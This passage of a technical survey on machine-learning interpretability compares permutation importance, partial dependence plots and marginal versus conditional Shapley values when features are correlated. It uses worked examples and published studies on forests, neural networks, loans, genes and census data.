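This does not explain why $x_1$ and $x_2$ both gain in the ten-feature simulation, where both matter. Part of the reason may be how the score is calculated. Breiman's original method scores each tree separately, on examples left out of its training sample, and averages the scores. Suppose that in the two-cluster example the outcome is $x_1+x_2$, and half of the trees split only on $x_1$ and the other half only on $x_2$. The correct score is then 0.32 for both features. The forest's combined prediction gives this score, because the trees' errors cancel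 in the corners. Scoring the trees one by one gives 0.64, because each tree's error counts in full.

However, Borgonovo and colleagues also found inflated scores, and their formula uses the combined prediction. Hooker and colleagues offer another explanation. A forest averages neighbouring outcomes, which pulls its predictions at the extremes towards the middle and lowers the scores of all features. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise and fall together, their sum has nearly twice the variance it would have if they were independent. The trees therefore split on these two features more often, which reduces the pull and raises their scores relative to those of the other features.

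*TRIP* (2025) checks whether shuffling a feature makes a forest extrapolate. For each shuffled point, it measures the distance to the training examples in the same leaf, averaged over the trees. It then compares this distance with the one for an artificial feature that is independent of all the others. If the distance for a real feature is significantly larger, the forest is extrapolating and the feature's score is suspect. The check doesn't require estimating how the features depend on each other.

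### Why networks fluctuate instead

Hooker and colleagues also trained 100 neural networks, each with 20 hidden units, on the same two-feature data. The standard deviation of the predictions across the networks rose sharply away from the data. They describe this as a variance problem, in which a network's predictions swing up or down in the corners, much as high-degree polynomials oscillate outside the range of their data.

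Random swings still raise the score on average, because squared error penalises them in either direction. For a shuffled row $x'$ with true outcome $y$, the expected squared error of a randomly chosen network is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x'))^2\big] = (y-\bar f(x'))^2 + s(x')^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction of all networks and $s$ their standard deviation. The second term is never negative. If $s$ is 0.3 for a quarter of the shuffled rows and close to zero elsewhere, an irrelevant feature scores about 0.02 even when the average network is exactly right. In the ten-feature simulation, a feature would need a weight of about 0.37 to earn the same score.

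Averaging the predictions of many networks before calculating the score is a partial remedy, because it removes most of the formula's second term. Averaging the scores of separate networks does not remove it. Neither method helps with a forest's error in the corners, because the same error appears in different forests.

Variance may also explain why the network did well with 2,000 examples, since more data and a better fit usually reduce it. But the problem persisted in other simulations. Chamma and colleagues used 300 examples and 100 features in ten groups, with correlations of up to 0.8 within each group, and tested which features had a score significantly above zero. With ordinary shuffling, a deep neural network's false-positive rate rose above the intended 5% as the correlation increased. In further simulations with 50 features and a correlation of 0.8, ordinary shuffling did not keep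 the rate at 5% across five kinds of outcome and sample sizes from 100 to 1,000. However, it ranked the features about as accurately as a shuffle that respects the dependence between them. In these tests, the scores were much more reliable for ranking features than for deciding whether a feature matters at all.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Partial dependence plots average predictions over the same kind of unrealistic rows, so they have the same errors. In the two-cluster example with $y=x_1$, the correct plot for $x_1$ is a line with slope 1, and the correct plot for $x_2$ is flat. If a quarter of the trees split on $x_2$, the forest's plots have average slopes between the two clusters of 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. A reader would conclude that $x_2$ has a third of the effect of $x_1$.

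The ICE curves for individual examples show where this comes from. Hooker and colleagues drew each curve as a solid line over the values of $x_1$ that were plausible given the example's $x_2$. The curves matched the true relationship reasonably well within these regions but could differ greatly from it outside them. The networks' curves varied more, while the forests' had a systematic bias that made the effect of $x_2$ look larger than it was.

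Averaging the curves hides this difference because it weights realistic and unrealistic points equally. Molnar and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the model uses interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Plotting the curves separately may reveal the extrapolation.

Dropping the implausible parts before averaging creates a new error. At high values of $x_1$, only the examples with high $x_2$ remain, so the average would mix some of the effect of $x_2$ into the apparent effect of $x_1$. Hooker and colleagues could calculate the plausible range exactly because they used simulated data, but with real data the analyst has to estimate it.

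### Bike rentals

Hooker and colleagues compared two importance scores on hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features, then ranked the features by ordinary permutation importance. For the second score, they shuffled a feature, trained a new forest on the shuffled data, and measured how much accuracy fell. The new forest learns to ignore the shuffled column, so the score doesn't rely on predictions for combinations absent from its training data.

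Many features ranked similarly on both lists. The most notable exception was temperature, which appeared important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst who used the ordinary ranking to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from extrapolation. The data also include the "feels like" temperature, the season and the month, so a retrained forest can recover most of the accuracy it lost. Temperature would therefore score lower with retraining than without it, even if the model extrapolated perfectly. The two rankings measure different things, and unlike in the simulations, there is no correct ranking to compare them with.

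### Is it a bias or a different question?

Statisticians had noticed problems with forest importance scores well before this explanation. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) found that the scores are unreliable when features have different numbers of categories. The scores of useless features with many categories varied so much that one of them could outrank the only informative feature in a single run. The simulated features were independent, although Hooker and colleagues also cite the paper as evidence about correlated features.

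*Conditional variable importance for random forests*, a 2008 follow-up by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, examined correlated features. They simulated twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other, and found that forests greatly overstated the importance of those four. The first of their two explanations is that trees choose one feature at a time, so a feature that is merely correlated with an influential one looks useful in the early splits. One of the four had a weight of zero, but a later paper calculated that its correlation with the outcome was about 0.79. A feature with a weight of −5 that was uncorrelated with the other features had a correlation of only −0.36 with the outcome.

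The second reason is the shuffle itself. It would leave the data's distribution unchanged only if the feature $X_j$ were independent of both the outcome $Y$ and the other features $Z$:

$$P(Y,X_j,Z) = P(Y,Z)\,P(X_j).$$

A score above zero is evidence against this equation, but a correlation between $X_j$ and $Z$ is enough to make the equation fail. Strobl and colleagues considered this correlation uninteresting and proposed shuffling $X_j$ only among examples with similar values of the other features.

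Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, including Strobl, partly defended ordinary shuffling in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010). They used the same twelve features and confirmed that forests give the correlated ones higher scores, but the inflation was negligible when no feature affected the outcome. They argue that whether to call the higher scores a bias depends on the application. Geneticists searching for a disease-causing variant often test markers that are correlated with it because they lie nearby on the genome. High scores for the whole group can help to locate the variant, even if most of its neighbours have no effect of their own.

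The letter to the editor *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* makes a similar concession. It calls a high score for a merely correlated feature "not outright wrong" because there are several concepts of importance, but warns that users familiar with regression coefficients may expect something else. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the choice between concepts as a matter of degree. Their version of the restricted shuffle has a threshold that moves the score between a feature's overall importance and what it adds to the other features.

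The restricted shuffle can substantially underestimate the importance of strongly correlated features, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). In the ten-feature simulation, it lowers the correct score of $x_1$ from 0.167 to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, even though the weight of $x_1$ is still 1. Borgonovo and colleagues, however, treat 0.033 as the true value, and by that standard even the linear model's ordinary score is five times too high. Molnar and colleagues note that changing the shuffle changes the interpretation of the score.

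Ordinary shuffling also has an advantage for finding out what a particular model relies on. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change in the prediction when a feature takes an independent value is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on that feature. The restricted shuffle has no such guarantee. If two columns are identical, it never changes either one, so both score zero even if the model relies heavily on one of them.

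Hooker and colleagues treat importance scores as estimates of what the unknown true function would give, but they also allow for a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. In an audit, the score of 0.02 for $x_2$ in the two-cluster forest is not an error. A quarter of the trees use $x_2$, and changing $x_2$ alone changes the forest's prediction, but only at combinations of values that the data do not contain.

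## Choosing what to explain: the model or the data

An importance score can describe either the fitted model or the process behind the data, and an analyst faces the same choice when explaining a single prediction. With Shapley values, the analyst makes this choice by picking one of two ways to fill in the features that are not yet known. When features are dependent, one way can credit a feature that the model ignores, and the other can give different credits to models that make the same prediction for every real input.

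### The Shapley value and its two value functions

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee gets the average amount by which profit rises when they join the colleagues who are already there. In machine learning, the players are the features, and the value $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ features, the credit of feature $i$ is

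$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

When all features are known, $v$ is the model's prediction $f(x)$, and when none are, it is the average prediction. The credits always add up to the difference between the two.

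For the sets in between, the analyst has to fill in the unknown features $X_{\bar S}$ around the known values $x_S$. The two usual definitions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The marginal version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known values, while the conditional version uses only values consistent with the known ones. Suppose the hospital's analyst knows that a patient is pregnant but doesn't know the patient's sex. The marginal value averages the predictions for pregnant women and pregnant men equally, and the conditional value uses only the predictions for pregnant women. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

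The best-known software for these calculations is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined its credits with the conditional expectation but approximated that with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that the marginal expectation is the right definition, not just an approximation. SHAP's documentation now lists the marginal version as the default for linear models and describes it as "true to the model". According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the SHAP software for tree models also default to it. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Readers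 therefore can't tell from the term "SHAP value" which version an analyst computed, and Sarpong and Commey want authors to report which one they used.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the model is simply $f = x_1$. At the point (1, 1) it predicts 1, and its average prediction is 0. The two definitions give these values:

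| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is not. The marginal version then draws $x_1$ from its overall distribution, which has a mean of 0. The conditional version draws it from the examples with $x_2 = 1$, where its mean is 0.9. The marginal credits are

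$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0,$$

and the conditional credits are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.45.$$

So $x_2$ gets almost half of the conditional credit, although changing it never changes the prediction. With a correlation of $\rho$, its credit is $\rho/2$, which is zero only if the features are uncorrelated.

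Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider such credit a fault. They propose an axiom called Dummy, which requires $\phi_i = 0$ whenever

$$f(x_i, x_{-i}) = f(x_i', x_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\, x_i' \text{ and } x_{-i}.$$

Marginal credits always satisfy it. If the model ignores feature $i$, then learning its value never changes $v_{\text{marg}}$, so every term in the Shapley formula is zero.

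One of the axioms behind the Shapley value confusingly has the same name. *The Explanation Game* (2019) states it as the requirement that a player who never changes the value of the *game* gets no credit. Conditional credits do satisfy this version. In the example, learning $x_2$ raises the conditional value from 0 to 0.9, so $x_2$ contributes to the game even though the model ignores it. Janzing and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox in the same way, using an example with two yes/no features that always agree.

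The distinction matters because people often justify Shapley values by their axioms. Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies a short list of axioms, but his theorem assumes the game is given, so it doesn't determine the choice of $v$. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether the axioms suit this purpose at all and argues, for instance, that there is no reason for the importance of interacting features to be additive.

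Sundararajan and Najmi also found that unused features got credit in real data. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The other seven still got non-zero conditional credits. Part of this credit may come from how they estimated the conditional expectation, by averaging over patients with the same or similar known values. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, exact matching leaves only that patient, and every feature gets the same credit whatever the model does. But the problem also occurs in the worked example, where the conditional expectation is exact.

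Conditional credits also depend on which features the analyst chooses to list. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the credit of the others. Suppose the data in the example also contain $x_3$, which always equals $x_2$. In a third of the orders $x_1$ comes first and gets 1, and in the rest it gets 0.1, so its credit falls from 0.55 to 0.40. The features $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 0.30 each. The model has not changed, but the one feature it uses now has less credit than the two it does not use combined. The marginal credits would be 1, 0 and 0.

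### Different credits for identical predictions

Marginal credits have the opposite fault. Suppose now that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, still with a mean of 0. Then $x_1$, $x_2$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ make the same prediction for every real input. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the marginal credit is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i).$$

At the point (1, 1), all three models predict 1, and the credits are:

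| Model | Marginal credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | (11, −10) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The conditional credits are equal because the value of either feature determines the other. Whichever feature comes first in an order raises the value from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. The marginal credits of 11 and −10 come from the third model's predictions on inputs that never occur in the data, such as (1, 0), for which it predicts 11.

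The hospital's models show the same effect. For a pregnant woman, they all predict a stay of 3 days, which is 2.42 days below the average of 5.42. But the marginal value with only pregnancy known depends on the prediction for a pregnant man, about whom the models disagree. This changes how much of the 2.42 days goes to each feature:

| Model | Prediction for a pregnant man | Marginal credit for sex | Marginal credit for pregnancy |
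|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that starts with pregnancy | 3 | −0.25 | −2.17 |
| Linear model | 4 | −0.50 | −1.92 |
| Tree that starts with sex | 6 | −1.00 | −1.42 |
| Linear model with a weight of 10 on "male" times "pregnant" | 14 | −3.00 | +0.58 |

According to the last row, her pregnancy made the predicted stay longer. The conditional credits are −0.29 for sex and −2.13 for pregnancy in all four models.

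Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved that conditional credits are always stable in this sense. For any two models $f$ and $g$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi_i^{\text{cond}}(f) - \phi_i^{\text{cond}}(g)\big)^2\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(X) - g(X)\big)^2\Big],$$

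where the expectations are over real inputs. Two models that nearly agree on the data therefore have nearly the same conditional credits on average. With dependent features, there may be no such limit for marginal credits.

In one of their examples, two features share a part with a standard deviation of 1, and each has its own noise with a small standard deviation $\delta$. The model is $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{\delta}$. When $\delta = 0.01$, its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.14, but its marginal credits are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, which each have a standard deviation of about 10 and almost cancel. As $\delta$ shrinks, the predictions approach zero and the credits grow without limit.

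This can cause trouble for a company that retrains its models. Lenders in the United States have to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at a financial company, point out that retraining can change marginal explanations a lot. An applicant could get the same decision from the old and new models but different reasons for it.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) looked for such differences in practice. It took the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and ranked each model's features by their average SHAP values. For some features, the ten rankings differed substantially. Those models may also have disagreed about real inputs, so extrapolation may not explain all of the difference.

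### Letting the application decide

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22" because both have serious problems. Chen and colleagues disagree and consider each function right for its own purpose.

If a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why the bank's model gave a bad score and what would improve it. A feature that the model ignores can't explain the score or improve it, so the Dummy axiom is reasonable here and the credits should be marginal. A biologist who trains a model to find genes that affect a disease has little interest in the model itself. Many other models would fit the data equally well, and a gene is still interesting if one of them leaves it out. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues reject the Dummy axiom and recommend conditional credits.

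There is a precise sense in which conditional credits describe the data. If the model is perfect, meaning that $f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ for the outcome $Y$, then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The formula no longer contains the model, so an analyst who knew the distribution of the data could calculate the credits without training one. Every perfect model therefore has the same conditional credits, which makes them a poor guide to how a model works internally.

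Chen and colleagues expect most users of explainable AI to want the marginal version, since the goal is usually to explain the model. In a later review, Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend marginal credits for studying a model's functional form and conditional credits for studying which information the model depends on. Critics question whether credits that rest on extrapolation are "true to the model" in any useful sense. Readers can also check the argument from applications against the three studies that Chen and colleagues offer for it.

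All three use linear models, for which the marginal formula is exact. Chen and colleagues derived a faster way to calculate the conditional credits, which assumes that the features are normally distributed. They first tried it on the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), with feature means of 0. The marginal credits are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.99, the conditional credits are about 1, 2.5 and 2.5, so they barely reflect the difference between the weights of 2 and 3.

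### Mortality and an unused feature

The first real dataset came from a US health survey of 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI), then calculated credits with and without BMI among the features to explain.

The marginal credit of BMI was zero for everyone, but its conditional credit was not, because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. The other features' credits were lower than when BMI was left off the list. Both results follow from the definitions, as in the example with $f = x_1$. The study mainly shows that correlations in ordinary health data are strong enough to make a visible difference.

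Chen and colleagues think such credit can help check for bias. If a lender removes a sensitive feature such as ethnicity from its model, but other features still carry much of the same information, a conditional credit for ethnicity would reveal this. Sundararajan and Najmi instead warn that such credit could lead a fairness reviewer to conclude wrongly that the model is sensitive to the feature itself.

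One view concerns whether the model takes ethnicity as an input, and the other concerns whether its predictions are related to ethnicity. A conditional credit can't separate these questions, since the three models with $x_1 = x_2$ had the same conditional credits no matter which feature they used. A reviewer who also calculates marginal credits can see whether the model uses the feature directly. Chen and colleagues note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

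### Loans and a test that favours one side

For the second study, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a website where people lent money to each other, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by the credit assigned to them in the explanation, set the features to their average values one at a time in that order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each of up to ten changes. (The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment.) If the explanation is good, the predicted risk should fall quickly.

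The risk fell far more when the ranking used marginal credits. But the test made this outcome certain. In logistic regression, the log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting feature $i$ to its average changes them by

$$\beta_i\,(\mu_i - x_i) = -\phi_i^{\text{marg}}.$$

The marginal credit is the drop that the test measures. Changing the features in order from highest marginal credit to lowest therefore produces the largest possible total drop after any given number of changes, so the conditional ranking could at best have tied.

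*Explaining by Removing* (2020) found the same kind of advantage in tests on handwritten digits. These tests remove the pixels that an explanation ranks as important and measure how the model's output changes. When the test replaced removed pixels with zeros, explanations that also used fixed replacement values scored best. When the test used a second model trained to handle missing pixels, explanations based on that model scored best.

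The size of the gap in the loan study still shows that the features were correlated enough for applicants following conditional credits to change entries that matter little to the model. It also confirms that marginal credits are the right ones for a person who can change single entries in an application without changing the others. Real applicants can rarely do that. They can't change their age, which was one of the features, and someone who takes a better-paid job may change several entries at once. Setting one feature to its average can also create an applicant unlike any in the data, and the predicted improvement then depends on extrapolation.

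A more recent experiment, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), tested explanations on people. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases such as loans and payments were risky. Each case came with the model's score and either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation. In 3,735 reviews, none of the eight reliably improved accuracy. Conditional explanations raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%, while the 11% rise with marginal explanations was within the margin of error.

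For these analysts, the choice between conditional and marginal explanations affected confidence but not accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used fast approximations of the credits, which picked the correct top feature in 63% of conditional explanations and 80% of marginal ones. The task also differed from the one Chen and colleagues had in mind, because the analysts were judging cases and didn't need to change a prediction.

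### Genes and the choice of model

The third study used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues wanted to know which credits better identify the genes that determine how a patient responds to a drug. Nobody knows all of these genes for real drugs, so they simulated the response. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus normally distributed noise.

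Chen and colleagues then trained a Lasso, a linear model whose penalty on the absolute size of its weights sets many of them to exactly zero. If two genes are strongly correlated, a Lasso often keeps one and drops the other. They ranked all the genes by the average size of their credits and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top. Both versions did better than a random ranking, and conditional credits found more of the 40 at each position in the list.

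Conditional credits did better here because the Lasso had dropped some of the relevant genes, and spreading credit across correlated genes gave some to the dropped ones. This does not make conditional credits the correct measure of which genes matter. If the analyst had the true function instead of a Lasso, marginal credits would be zero for the 960 irrelevant genes and would identify the 40 relevant ones perfectly, while conditional credits would also go to irrelevant genes that are correlated with relevant ones.

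Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, and the result supports this reading. In the example with $x_1 = x_2$, the Lasso penalty is the same for the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The squared penalty is 1 for the first two, 0.5 for the third and 221 for $11x_1 - 10x_2$, so it favours an even split. At (1, 1), the model with the even split has marginal credits of (0.5, 0.5), which equal its conditional credits.

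Marginal credits found more of the 40 genes with the Elastic Net than with the Lasso, and about as many as conditional credits found with the Lasso. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while preparing to compute the conditional credits took six hours on a 2018 laptop. An analyst who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation, at least when a linear model is adequate.

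The simulated response limits what the study can show about real drugs. The true relationship was a sum, which suits linear models, but real genes can interact. The correlations between genes, which make the Lasso's choices arbitrary, were real. The study is good evidence that marginal credits for a model with few non-zero weights can miss relevant features, and that spreading the credit can recover some of them.

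It is weaker evidence that conditional credits identify causes. In the example with $f = x_1$, a follow-up experiment on $x_2$ would find no effect, even though $x_2$ has a credit of 0.45. *MinShap* (2026) describes a similar limit for choosing features. In its example, $x_1$ influences $x_2$, which influences $x_3$, which influences the outcome. Once $x_3$ is known, the other two add nothing to the prediction, so a researcher looking for the smallest useful set of features would need only $x_3$. But if the variance of $x_1$ is 1 and each later step adds noise with a variance of 1, the Shapley shares of the explained variance are 0.33 for $x_1$, 0.83 for $x_2$ and 1.83 for $x_3$.

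Restricting the orders can build knowledge of causes into the credits. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that fit the causal structure. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the example with a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ always comes first and the conditional credits are (1, 0). If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are (0.1, 0.9). Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in their review that the causal structure is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

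### When the choice makes no difference

The two versions agree when features are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest looking for ways to rewrite a model in terms of independent underlying factors. An analyst could then change one factor at a time without creating unrealistic inputs.

Miroshnikov and colleagues propose treating each group of dependent features as a single player. If the groups are independent of each other, each group's marginal and conditional credits are equal, even if the features inside a group are strongly correlated. In the examples above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together get a credit of 1 from every model under both definitions. Sex and pregnancy together get −2.42 days in all four hospital models.

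Grouping removes the disagreement because it does not divide credit within each group. A bank could tell an applicant that income and occupation together lowered the score, but the applicant would not know which of the two the model uses.

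## Is an explanation that extrapolates true to the model?

Chen and colleagues describe marginal credits as true to the model, even though these credits depend on predictions for inputs that don't occur, such as the pregnant man. Defenders accept this dependence because they want to know how a function responds to each of its inputs. Critics object that the credits can be wrong about the predictor people actually use. Much of the disagreement comes from two ideas of what "the model" is.

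### The case for intervening

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a real person from the numbers that a program receives. In the real world, pregnancy depends on sex. But inside the hospital's program, "male" and "pregnant" are two separate entries, and changing one doesn't change the other. To measure the effect of an entry, an analyst should therefore set it to a value and leave the rest alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting features to chosen values, as opposed to observing that they have those values. Setting some entries doesn't affect the distribution of the others, so

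$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value. The conditional value is the expected output after *observing* $x_S$, which also gives information about the other features. The argument doesn't require knowing how the real features affect each other. Its only causal premise is that a program's inputs determine its output.

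Janzing and colleagues also tested the methods on linear functions, using simulated data and motion data from smartphones. They took $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ as the correct credit and measured how far each method's credits were from it. Marginal credits came closer, but this formula is the marginal credit of a linear model, so marginal credits could differ from it only through estimation error.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, made the reverse comparison. They warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and report that their own method comes closer to the true Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional ones. Neither comparison can decide between the two definitions, because each takes one of them as the standard.

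Sundararajan and Najmi have a stronger argument, about the direction of a feature's effect. In their example, the model is $f = 100x + y$, and the data contain three equally common combinations of $(x, y)$: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing $y$ from 0 to 1 always raises the prediction by 1. Yet when $x = 1$, the conditional credit of $y$ is about 16 for $y = 0$ and −8 for $y = 1$, because every example with $y = 0$ has $x = 1$ and therefore a high prediction. Someone who inferred the function's behavior from these credits would think that raising $y$ lowers the prediction. The marginal credits are −0.67 for $y = 0$ and 0.33 for $y = 1$, so they rise with $y$, as the prediction does.

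They also object that conditional credits for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the credits, which would be awkward for a forest. In their example, $y$ gets 22.5 from one model and 0 from the other, but 13.25 from the two combined. The mismatch arises only because they list one feature for each separate model but both for the sum. If the analyst lists both features every time, $y$ gets 11.25 and 2 from the separate models, which add up to 13.25.

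Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the conditional method treats correlation as causation. In the earlier example with $f = x_1$, the credits that respect the causal order were (1, 0) or (0.1, 0.9), depending on which feature causes the other. Their average, (0.55, 0.45), is the conditional result. Rozenfeld shows that this holds for any two-feature model, and concludes that the conditional method assumes causal links in both directions between correlated features, whether or not any exist.

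The algebra is correct, but a conditional credit can be a claim about information rather than causation. Someone who learns $x_2$ can better predict the model's output, whatever the causal relationships are. Rozenfeld's objection does apply to anyone who reads the credit of 0.45 as a reason to change $x_2$.

Rozenfeld considers extrapolation a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, but considers the conditional method flawed in principle. Calling extrapolation a practical problem is fair for the 52-year-old pregnant woman, since a larger dataset would include women like her. It is less apt for the pregnant man, because no dataset can contain the outcome that a better model should predict for him. Rozenfeld expects that analysts can often find at least a partial remedy even for impossible combinations.

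### Where marginal credits mislead about real inputs

Frye and colleagues tested marginal credits on a task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. For 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number $z$. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features were readings of $-z$ instead. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual points, correctly identified all the outliers. An explanation of why a point is an outlier should give the five largest credits to the five reversed features. Marginal credits failed this test for about a quarter of outliers with very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional credits failed far less often.

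The errors come from the splicing. Filling in some features of a normal point from a point with the opposite $z$ mixes the signs, which creates new outliers. One could argue that the marginal credits are faithful to the forest because it does give those mixtures high scores. But an analyst who asks why the forest flagged a particular point wants to know about the five reversed features, and the marginal credits often go to others.

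In their second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched only the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. The marginal credit for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional credit stayed about the same.

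This is possible because other entries reveal a person's sex. If $x_1 = \Psi(x_2, \dots, x_n)$ for every real person, then

$$\tilde f(x_2, \dots, x_n) = f\big(\Psi(x_2, \dots, x_n),\, x_2, \dots, x_n\big)$$

makes the same predictions as $f$ without taking $x_1$ as an input. Frye and colleagues conclude that the two networks have the same gender bias and that the marginal method hides it. Janzing and colleagues' argument leads to the opposite verdict, since the second network no longer responds to the entry for sex. Both descriptions of the network are accurate. But the experiment is a warning to auditors, because a developer could bring the marginal credit for sex down to zero while changing almost nobody's prediction.

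A third problem appears when analysts average the credits over a dataset and read the result as each feature's share of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues simulated data that can be read as disease severity, treatment and death. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones get intensive treatment. The model correctly predicts a mortality of 0.9 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones without intensive treatment, which lowers either figure by 0.1. The treatment's average credit towards the actual outcome is then −0.023 with the marginal method and 0.054 with the conditional one.

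The marginal figure is negative because treated patients are sicker and die more often, while the treatment itself lowers the prediction. The figure correctly describes the direct effect of the treatment entry, but it can't be a share of accuracy, because the model would be slightly less accurate without that entry. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative value in real data, for a network that estimated the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from closely related lengths and weights.

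In their last comparison, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of those ten features. The first forest's conditional credits matched the accuracy gained by adding each feature and retraining. They take this as evidence that conditional credits show which features are most predictive, but it also illustrates the earlier point that these credits reveal little about how a particular model works.

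### Is the fault in Shapley values?

Kumar and colleagues treat the conflict as a reason to doubt Shapley explanations in general. When a dataset contains a calculated feature such as $x_3 = x_1x_2$, the marginal method fills in $x_3$ separately, which almost always breaks the equation. The conditional method requires up to $2^d$ different distributions for $d$ features.

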